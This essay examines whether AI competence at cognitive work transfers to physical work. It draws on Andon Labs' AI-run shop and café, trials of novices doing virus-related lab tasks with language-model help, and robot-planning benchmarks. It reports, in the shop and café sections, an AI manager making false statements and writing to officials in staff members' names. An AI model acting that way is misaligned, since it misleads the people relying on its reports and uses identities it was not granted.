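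The account fell by $40,000 and revenue was $20,000, which implies total spending of about $60,000, including stock and decoration. That figure may be too low. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and two full-time workers at $22 and $24 an hour would earn almost $37,000 over twenty weeks, for a total of about $74,000. Either the staff worked far fewer hours than that, or Andon Labs was paying some of the bills separately.

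Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life. The shop took in $20,000 over five months, or about $130 a day. The model also cost $20,000 for five months, or about $4,000 a month, almost as much as the shop's best-paid employee would earn working full time. At that cost, and with the shop losing money, the system is still well short of doing a manager's job at a competitive cost.

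For months, people turned up, opened the doors and did roughly what Luna asked. That matters more as evidence about labour than the shop's finances, because a shop can fail for reasons unrelated to how its staff are managed. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and an employee told reporters that much of the stock came from Amazon. According to SFist, the founders did not expect to make money.

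### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an AI agent called Mona in charge. Making coffee and sandwiches takes more physical work than minding a shop, and food spoils. Mona started with a lease and used it to draw up a prioritised list of tasks, which included registering a food business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it posted job advertisements within days, read the applications, rejected applicants with too little speciality coffee experience and hired two baristas. According to Daily Sabah, it also arranged electricity and internet contracts, secured food-handling and outdoor seating permits, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

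The café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up almost a third of it. Few ordinary cafés could expect such offers. An Associated Press report in May put sales at over $5,700. Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, although some of the money had been spent on setting up.

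In June, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) described a menu with avocado toast, ham and cheese sandwiches and cinnamon buns. By November most of the customers had gone. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

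According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese retelling of a visit that month, Mona stopped ordering fresh food after the baristas had to throw away unsold pastries during the summer. The only thing left to eat was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, saw the empty display and left. By then Andon Labs had moved Mona from its original model, Google's Gemini, to a newer OpenAI model, but the café still had no buns. The account is second-hand and gets the café's opening date wrong, so its details need some caution.

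### Poor judgement or a missing body

A useful way to sort these failures is to ask whether a competent person managing the business by phone and chat from another city would have made the same mistake. If not, the agent's lack of a body is a poor explanation for it. None of Andon Labs' three trials included such a person for comparison, so sorting the failures is a matter of judgement.

In the clearest failure of cognition, Luna did not apply the attendance policy it had written for the shop's employee handbook, even though one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. A language model does not carry memories from one month to the next as a person does, so an agent that runs for months has to save notes and search them later. A rule it never looks up does not affect what it does. The policy was still saved, and Stan reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the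 rules and then consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that.

Luna was lenient with everyone. Entrepreneur counts 27 late arrivals, to which Luna responded only with some version of "no worries". It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. In Stan's account, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no action under the worker's contract. The two accounts could both be true if the warnings came separately from the friendly replies. In either case, Luna had the information it needed to see that the shop would be empty, because employees told it they would be late or asked for the day off.

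The vending agents were also eager to please, which may come from training models to be agreeable. If so, different training might fix it, but greater skill at mathematics would not. Etailment reports that Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said less considerate models had made more money in tests. He also thought a human boss would have dismissed the late worker much sooner.

Luna made several other mistakes that a remote manager with a decent memory and some common sense would have avoided. It posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. When a worker asked for a small advance on her wages, it offered to send the money through Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, adds that Luna made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone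 in Afghanistan.

The unusable stock in Stockholm is a more mixed case. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these examples from Andon Labs' own account, along with the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

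Mona wasn't in the kitchen to see that it had no stove, which made it easier to buy ten dozen eggs by mistake, but the mistake happened because Mona didn't ask. A person working from another city would have asked what there was to cook on before buying the eggs, and would have known that canned tomatoes make a wet sandwich. Mona made the same mistake with the 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves that Daily Sabah lists. At ten customers a day and one napkin each, the napkins would last 600 days.

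Mona's decision to stop ordering pastries, if Kenh14's account is right, shows a problem that a manager's absence does cause. The till records every sale, and somebody presumably reports what gets thrown away, but nothing records the customers who saw an empty display and left. Judged by those records alone, ordering nothing looks like a success because waste falls to zero. An owner behind the counter would have noticed the customers' disappointment on the first day. A good remote manager would have asked the baristas, who knew about it, so even here better judgement could have made up for much of what Mona couldn't see.

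Luna depended on others to discover misconduct too. The dismissed worker had also left his post, taken the company's card home and thrown good merchandise in the bin, according to World Journal, and Andon Labs' engineers had to investigate repeatedly. Cameras can catch some of this, but only if the system checks the right footage and understands it, whereas a person in the room might notice the merchandise in the bin.

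Most of the failures that reporters describe are therefore failures of memory, judgement or firmness, and better models could plausibly fix many of them. This moderately supports the inference from cognitive work, because management may improve as general ability does. But current test scores guarantee little about how well a model will manage people. Luna's model could write programs and draft a sensible attendance policy, yet it let a worker come in late seventeen times.

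### The people behind the agents

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote for Andon Market's website, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to consult its "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. That count may well be accurate, but most of those decisions are about things like orders of tinned fish and greeting cards, and people handled several decisions that could have ended the experiment.

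Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits. Its researchers read Luna's messages to the staff, and its people handle personnel matters, including workers' pay when Luna cancels a shift. According to etailment, the company's people have stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the workers monitored it. Axel Backlund, the other founder, said that people always supervise high-stakes decisions.

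The dismissal in August is the best-documented case. People at Andon Labs started the review, pointed Luna to its own handbook, checked its recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the company acknowledging that Luna "needed a nudge", and reports that Luna thought a person should talk to the worker. Pirate Wires visited after the dismissal and found one of his colleagues still working there, although World Journal describes the dismissed worker as the last employee.

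That colleague called it the easiest job he'd ever had and his boss "a damn near non-entity". Another employee, Kaia Rivera, told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. The workers did part of the managing by reminding Luna of what it had lost track of, catching its mistakes and keeping the shop going when its instructions made no sense. The baristas who explained about the eggs did the same. Experienced staff also do this for bad human managers, but it means the trial tested Luna and its employees together.

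The employees also had unusual reasons to be patient. Andon Labs guaranteed their pay and legal protections whatever Luna did, and told them they were part of an experiment. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for the startup. This is too harsh, since the failures are informative and Andon Labs has publicised many of them itself. But the publicity affects the results, because it brings in customers who want to see an AI's shop and gives the company a reason to keep paying for a business that an ordinary owner might have closed.

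### The employer and the law

Luna and Mona do not legally employ anyone. Software cannot be a party to an employment contract, so the employer has to be a person or an organisation such as a company. If Luna fails to pay a worker, the worker can sue Andon Labs. The company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "for now" (Fortune, 2026). Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection. The inspectors had a company to hold responsible, which they would not have if an agent were acting without an owner.

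Identity checks make it harder for such an agent to become an ordinary employer. In the United States, someone acting for the employer must examine each new employee's documents and sign a form, under penalty of perjury, confirming that the employee may work there. Banks must identify the people who open accounts and the owners of companies that open them. Luna could pay its staff because people had already passed these checks. In Sweden, many official services require BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals. According to PYMNTS, Mona wrote to officials in the names of Andon Labs' staff, so an agent without an identity of its own may try to use someone else's.

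Odd jobs involve fewer checks. An American who hires a self-employed handyman does not have to complete the employment form, and a website that pays in cryptocurrency may avoid the worker's bank. An AI agent without an honest owner would therefore find it easier to hire fifty strangers for an afternoon each than to keep two employees for a year. The strangers might still refuse if they knew who was paying them.

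In September 2026, California also adopted a law against leaving decisions to fire people to AI alone. Andon Labs' handling of the dismissal in August already included a human review, and people did more of the work than the software did. At a larger company, though, human approval could easily become a formality. A manager who gets fifty recommendations in an afternoon, each with a neat summary of the worker's faults, will probably approve nearly all of them.

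The European Union's data protection law already gives people a general right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, has stricter rules for companies that organise work through apps. They must tell workers how automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. The directive also makes it easier for workers to prove that they are employees when a platform directs and controls their work.

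These rules fit Uber much better than Mona. The directive covers services that customers request at least partly online, that organise paid work as an essential part of the service, and that use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. RentAHuman may well qualify if it arranges work in the EU. A café that employs two baristas directly and sells coffee over the counter probably does not, even if software writes their schedules and messages them at night.

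## Guiding a person through skilled manual work

The agents Luna and Mona hired people who were already skilled. An AI system that could talk an unskilled person through a skilled job would need only someone with working hands and a phone. Several writers have predicted such systems, and some forecasters think AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold.

### The earpiece and the camera

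Marshall Brain's 2003 story *Manna* describes a fast-food restaurant where a program gives the staff their orders through headsets. When the toilets need cleaning, it tells an employee called Jane to put out the warning cone. Once she has done so and said "OK", it tells her to prop the door open, then to fetch the mop. Later it may send a colleague to inspect the room. It uses data from the cash registers to predict when the bins will be full. Live Science's *It Has Come to This* describes the workers in the story as the system's remote "manipulators" and "sensors". The program replaces the managers, while people still do the cleaning. Within a few years, in the story, nearly every American business with a large minimum-wage staff is installing something similar to compete.

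Headsets like these have since reached real restaurants. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reports that the chain's headsets will track how friendly its drive-through workers are. But tracking friendliness is much easier than teaching someone a skilled task such as repairing a fryer.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, took the idea further on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. He started from Moravec's paradox, noting that AI was automating programming while robot hands still struggled to open doors. If that continued, he said, people might wear earphones and glasses while an AI watched through cameras, told them what to do and drew a box around the thing to pick up. He called them "human meat robots" and thought the prospect dystopian. His colleague Sholto Douglas expected this phase to last only about a decade, because he thought robots lagged mainly for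 lack of recorded human movement to learn from. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the average person might earn more, since AI would make their labour more valuable.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a similar stage to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. He imagines companies with superintelligent AI paying millions of people to build factories. Workers who know nothing about construction would point their phones at the job, and the AI would tell them where each part goes and when they have it the wrong way round. A worker would be "kind of like a 'moist robot'", useful until real robots take over. Kokotajlo assumes an AI far more capable than any that exists, so trials of current models can't refute him, but they can reveal difficulties that would remain for any adviser who relies on someone else to do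 the manual work.

### Instruct, act, observe, correct

The system coaches by giving the person an instruction, observing the result, and correcting any mistake before giving the next instruction. Suppose someone who has never done any plumbing is fitting a kitchen tap, with his phone propped up in the cupboard under the sink. The system tells him to tighten a nut. He does, but when he turns on the water, the phone's camera shows drops forming around the joint, so the system tells him to give the nut another quarter turn.

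A camera can show where a nut is, but not how hard a beginner is pulling on the spanner. A plumber feels the resistance rise and stops before the thread strips. The system could ask whether the nut feels stiff, but a beginner doesn't know how stiff is too stiff. His hand may also block the camera's view of the nut when that view matters most.

Delay can do a lot of harm during a step, but it does little between steps, when the worker only has to wait. A saw can leave its line in less time than it takes to say "left a bit", and an AI may take much longer than that to reply. A Starbucks barista in San Francisco complained in 2026 that the company's AI assistant took 10 to 20 seconds to answer a question, and sometimes more than a minute to report that it had no answer.

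In *Generative Tutorial*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the waiting by preparing guidance in advance. Their system films a person's workspace through a headset and predicts how it will look after each step. Image and video models then show the next step in that person's kitchen, with the same glass and lime. When the researchers tested such models on 15 everyday tasks, 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos had at least one fault. One image showed the ingredients in a glass instead of a bowl.

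Even so, 24 people did four everyday tasks better with this system than with ready-made guidance, and moved through the steps faster. Presumably they could often tell when a picture was wrong, since most adults know what a properly made drink looks like, but the man under the sink doesn't know what correct plumbing looks like. Wu and colleagues recommend starting with actions that have visible results, can be undone, and do little harm if they go wrong.

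### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Even with a perfect camera and instant replies, an AI guiding a person would still face the problem of tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, in a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of the lean. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright.

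In 2014, the economist David Autor explained why computers had left some jobs to people. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because they could write down its rules, but nobody could write down how to crack an egg on the edge of a bowl. Autor wrote that engineers can get around this by training a machine on examples or by rearranging the surroundings until the job no longer needs the skill.

Having a person do the work avoids much of the difficulty, because people already know how to grip and turn things. Someone fixing a sink for the first time lacks only a plumber's feel for how tight a nut should be, which they can acquire by tightening nuts. Some knowledge that people call tacit has simply never been written down. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) observe that biologists use the term for any know-how an experiment requires, and warn against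 relying on beginners' lack of it to prevent misuse. An AI system can supply a missing fact in one sentence. A person can develop the feel only through practice, but the AI may shorten that practice if a sensor can measure what their hands are doing.

In *WeldAR*, Xu and Purnamasari (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet and fitted an attachment to the torch so that 24 novices could see live feedback on four aspects of their performance as they welded. The novices welded better overall than they did after video instruction, and the training also helped when they worked without the system. The feedback arrives during the movement, when spoken advice would come too late. But it depends on equipment designed for welding, so the result is little evidence of how well a general model could coach a plumber.

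A system that detects every mistake still needs a rule for which ones to mention. The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted to ask for help aloud while their hands were busy and to see diagrams on a screen. Most wanted the AI to interrupt only for critical errors, and one objected to the idea of a prompt every 30 seconds. Interrupting so rarely would suit people who know when to ask for help, but beginners often don't, so they may need more interruptions than an expert would want.

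The same instruction can also work for one person and fail for another. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) reports experiments in which people tried to rescue a failed robot by following requests for help written by language models. On the hardest of the four tasks, experts succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time and novices 41.4 per cent. Novices in a separate study, who followed requests written by people, did somewhat worse on all four tasks than the novices who followed the models' requests. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that models already word such requests at least as well as people do.

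### Where the loop already works

The closest thing to Manna in everyday use is voice-directed picking, which warehouses adopted long before language models could hold a conversation. A picker wears a headset, and a synthetic voice sends her to an aisle and a shelf. There she reads out a short number from a label, so the system can catch a mistake before she touches anything. Once the number is correct, the voice tells her how many boxes to take, and she confirms the quantity when she has them.

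Each part of the loop is easy in this job. An instruction is a few words long and always means the same thing. The picker already knew how to lift a box before she took the job. A computer without a camera can locate her from the number on the label, and she can correct a mistake with a short walk. The owners have used Autor's second solution by organising the building so that she doesn't need to remember where anything is.

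Berger and Ludwig (2007), in *Reducing Warehouse Employee Errors Using Voice-Assisted Technology That Provided Immediate Feedback*, studied an American food distributor that introduced such a system. Errors fell by more than half, to about one per thousand cases. The remaining errors may have been ones that checking the label can't catch, such as miscounting or taking a box from the neighbouring pile. Vendors also advertise faster picking, but independent measurements of speed are harder to find, and the gain depends on what the voice replaces. Voice instructions free a hand for workers who used to carry a paper list, but help less if they replace a wrist scanner.

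There is much less evidence that spoken instructions would work for a job like tiling a bathroom, where the worker needs skill and cannot check a label to confirm that the adhesive is thick enough.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best test so far of novices doing difficult manual work with AI help is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could use both, including the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies add to block dangerous questions.

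Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the laboratory work of making a virus. They were trained only in safety and, before the groups were known, in how to use a language model. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The language models looked more useful on lesser measures. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 stages, and at 21 of them the group with models had a higher completion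 rate.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The cell-growing result also matters for the argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected this task to be hard without a mentor, because it requires judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the people without language models managed it by using videos and written guides and trying repeatedly.

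### Why the trial settles so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with language models and five without, which is too few for a useful comparison. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, a difference that a trial of this size would probably have detected. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, expecting 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. Those forecasts come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have good records of predicting events.

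With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

The interval for a typical task runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. It includes both no effect and a doubling, which an employer would consider very useful. The researchers calculate an 85.5 per cent probability that the models helped at least a little. But the trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models on this kind of work. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk from AI in biology.

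The trial also tested a much looser arrangement than the earpiece and camera, in which participants decided when to ask for help and what to ask. The models saw only the pictures people chose to send, and 40 per cent of the group with models never sent one. Without a continuous view, the models couldn't warn a beginner who had just picked up the wrong bottle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. A model that watched continuously and could respond with a demonstration might do better, but we can't tell from this trial how much better.

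### Bad advice and clumsy hands

Language models help novices much more with written or computer-based tasks than with manual ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. This is about three and a half times the accuracy, although the study calls it 4.16 times more accurate because it compares odds. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with language models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with people using only the internet.

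Records of the laboratory trial suggest that the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory was due partly to bad advice from the models, and not only to beginners' lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed what participants and models had written to each other and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, likewise described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong" in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An expert might have spotted the errors. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

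If wrong answers caused many of the failures, better models should help, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This finding supports the inference from cognitive to physical work more than the trial does. But it concerns only the quality of the advice, and somebody would have to follow the advice in a laboratory to find out how much difference it makes.

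The UK AI Security Institute reports more encouraging findings from laboratories. In its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. However, the institute did not publish the success rates, and the link between use and success may exist because determined people both ask more questions and succeed more often. In the American trial, heavier users of the models were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

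The institute also found that, by mid-2025, models were better than experts at answering beginners' questions about photographs of experiments. This bears directly on whether a system can observe and correct work, but someone had already chosen the photographs and written the questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, warns that tests built on images from scientific papers can leave out the ambiguous pictures and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

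As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar randomised trial with that year's models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Any such trial is likely to be out of date by the time its results appear.

### Thirty steps

A long job can easily go wrong even when each step is fairly easy. Suppose a job has 30 steps and a novice with good instructions gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent.

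Now suppose that someone checks each step and catches and repairs four mistakes out of five. The chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The probability that the whole job succeeds is then 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, with the same novice and the same instructions.

Better instructions could achieve the same result only if they also prevented four mistakes out of five. That seems unlikely, because people often understand an instruction and still slip. Checking can catch these slips as well as mistakes caused by the instructions. If two mistakes in five come from the instructions and the other three are slips, perfect instructions would still leave a 3 per cent chance of failure at each step, and the whole job would succeed about 40 per cent of the time.

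These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, since a novice who struggles with one step will probably struggle with similar ones. In this example, though, the chance of success falls from 74 per cent to 60 per cent if nobody can check five of the 30 steps, perhaps because the pipes are already behind a wall. Permanent damage, such as a stripped thread, has the same effect because noticing it does not repair it.

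A check is of little use if the checker makes the same mistake as the instructor. A model that tells someone repairing a sink to buy the wrong fitting may well approve a photograph of it once it is installed. Turning on the water is a better check, because the joint will leak even if the model approved the fitting. The ability to see and repair mistakes therefore matters more than the quality of the first instruction, which is mostly what written tests of cognitive work measure.

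## Planning and supervising what a robot does

A language model can guide a robot much as it guides a novice working under a sink, provided the robot already has some skills, such as picking up a can or driving to a table. Planning and supervision are the parts of robot work closest to office work, because a model can do them by reading images and writing text. If success at cognitive work helps a model control robots at all, it should help with planning and supervision first.

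### Choosing from a list of skills

When asked how a robot would bring someone an apple, a language model may generate the answer that the robot could go to a shop and buy one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of an answer that makes sense but is useless to a robot in a kitchen. The paper's system, SayCan, has the model score a fixed list of skills instead of generating free text.

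The language model scores how likely each skill is to be a useful next step towards what the person asked for. A second neural network, trained by trial and error, uses the camera image to estimate the chance that the robot would complete the skill in its current situation. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product, p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ), where i is the instruction, s the current situation, ℓ the description of the skill and c its successful completion. SayCan then adds the chosen skill to the language model's input and scores every skill again. The robot stops when "done" gets the highest product.

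Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is facing a counter with an apple on it and no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of completing it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

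The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it chose by usefulness alone, and it might pick up the apple if it chose only by the chance of success. Using the product of the two, it goes to look for a sponge. Once it has found one, the usefulness of picking it up might rise to 0.7 and the chance of success to 0.85, and that skill would then have the highest product, about 0.6.

Ahn and colleagues tested a planning system, SayCan, with 101 instructions on a wheeled, one-armed robot. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence of actions 84 per cent of the time and the robot completed the task 74 per cent of the time. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Planning was almost as accurate there, but about one correct plan in four failed during execution, compared with one in eight in the mock kitchen. The gap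 between planning and execution was widest when the researchers added drawers. All 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

The researchers also replaced the language model, Google's PaLM, with a weaker one, FLAN, and kept the rest of the system the same. The share of correct plans fell from 84 to 70 per cent, and the share of completed tasks fell from 74 to 61 per cent. This is direct evidence that a better language model can make a robot more useful, although the robot dealt with only 15 objects and five places, which engineers had listed in advance.

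### Writing a program for the robot

A list of skills is awkward for a request such as "put the cup ten centimetres to the right of the plate", because it would need an entry for every distance. In *Code as Policies* (2022), also from Google, the language model writes a short program instead. Engineers supply functions for perception and movement, along with example commands and the code that carries them out. For the cup, the model might write a program that uses one function to find the plate's position, adds ten centimetres, and passes the result to another function that puts the cup there.

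A program can also repeat an action until a condition holds, such as pushing a drawer a little further until the camera shows it is shut. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the system has the model write it too. An engineer can read the program before the robot runs it.

This turns planning into programming, which language models have since become very good at. But an error-free program can still fail in a kitchen. A survey of code-writing models, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), calls physical grounding the central bottleneck. Code is exact, but a robot's movements vary between attempts and depend on the arm's calibration and what the gripper touches. If a program calls "grasp the cup" and then "lift", and the cup slips, the robot lifts an empty gripper unless the program checks the grip before lifting.

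Newer systems add such checks. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes two of these systems, ALRM and RACAS, which write code, run it and monitor the result in a loop.

### Models that watch the robot

Google DeepMind sells access to Gemini Robotics-ER, a series of models made to plan and supervise what a robot does. It calls them embodied-reasoning models, meaning that they reason about space, time and physical tasks. Version 1.5 appeared in 2025 and version 1.6 in April 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes version 2, which followed in July.

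To use it, a developer lists the robot's functions as tools and connects its cameras. If the task is to change a light bulb, the model receives the video and the request, then calls a tool with an instruction such as "pick up the new bulb". A vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements, moves the arm. The planning model keeps receiving video during the movement, so it can call the tool again if the bulb slips out of the gripper. When the bulb is tight, the planning model goes on to the next step. It can work out that step while the arm is still moving, so the robot doesn't have to pause for long.

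Unlike SayCan's language model, which received no images of the kitchen and could only rank skills, an ER model receives images from the robot's cameras and can write its own instructions, search the web or ask a person a question. In Google's demonstrations, ER 2 had Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot fetch a snack and coordinated two robots of different makes on a shared task.

Hansen and Xu tested how well ER 2 used its tools with a real robot, with a simulated one, and with a person who operated the robot remotely and followed the model's instructions. A person can make up for a robot's clumsiness, so more of the failures in the last setup come from the model's planning. ER 2 did better than version 1.6 in all three setups. The company ran these tests on its own product and compared it with its predecessor, not with a human planner.

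Planning and supervising a robot's work builds on general ability. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), states that the company built the model on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, with extra training data about physical tasks. However, Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line of models. A robot pouring coffee can't wait while a larger model reasons at length, so the models with the best mathematics scores may not be the ones that direct robots.

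### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, the startup behind Luna's shop and Mona's café, also tested whether language models could run a household robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot without arms, so people had to handle the butter and the robot's dexterity could not affect the result. The robot's own software built a map, steered around obstacles and drove to any point the model chose. The model could also turn the robot, drive it a set distance, take photographs, wait, return to the charger and exchange messages with people in the home.

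The six tasks were all parts of delivering butter to someone who asks for it. In one, the robot had to go to the front door and find the packages there. In another, the model had to work out which package held the butter, using a paper bag marked "keep refrigerated" as the clue. Each model tried each task five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout of the home beforehand then did the same tasks through a web page that gave them the same controls.

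The people succeeded 95 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40 per cent of the time, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37, GPT-5 at 30, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 at 27, Grok 4 at 23 and Llama 4 Maverick at 7. Each model made 30 attempts, so the top three are only one to three successes apart and their order means little, but the gap between the models and the people is far too large to be luck.

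Butter-Bench includes a person working under the same restrictions as the AI, which the shop and café trials did not. This comparison shows that a camera, a map and a few buttons were enough to do the job, so neither the models' lack of a body nor a lack of movement skill explains their failures. The same models did very well on written tests of reasoning, so this is the clearest evidence in robotics that such tests can be a poor guide to physical work, even to the part that consists only of deciding what to do.

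Sharrock and colleagues also conclude that training a model for embodied reasoning did not help, since ER 1.5 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That doesn't follow, because the two models may differ in size as well as training. The researchers note that ER 1.5 responds about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, and may be based on it. The right comparison would be with Flash, which they did not test.

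The robot company Figure has robots that can unload a dishwasher, even though the model that plans their actions has only 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading language models. Sharrock and colleagues infer that movement limits such demonstrations more than planning does. If so, a much better planner would add little to those robots until their movements improve.

### Programming a robot dog

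Engineers usually have to connect a robot to a computer and write software for it before a model can direct it. In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could help with this. It randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Each team got a four-legged robot and a day to make it fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

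The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write their own control program. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, where the other team believed wrong information online and gave up on the easiest method. That team connected only after the organisers gave them a hint, so the true gap was probably larger. However, the team without Claude was faster at writing a control program and at tracking where the robot was. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

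At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not even connect to the robot without human help. In the sequel to *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 averaged nine minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

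A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The manufacturer had supplied the software that lets the robot walk without falling over. So Opus 4.7 programmed a robot that already moved well, and did it far faster than people new to robotics. How it compares with a specialist is unclear.

Still, this is the best evidence so far that cognitive progress carries over to robots. Within a year, the model went from failing at the first obstacle to finishing in minutes, although Anthropic had made no special effort to train it for robotics. Its performance on the robot task improved along with its general programming ability.

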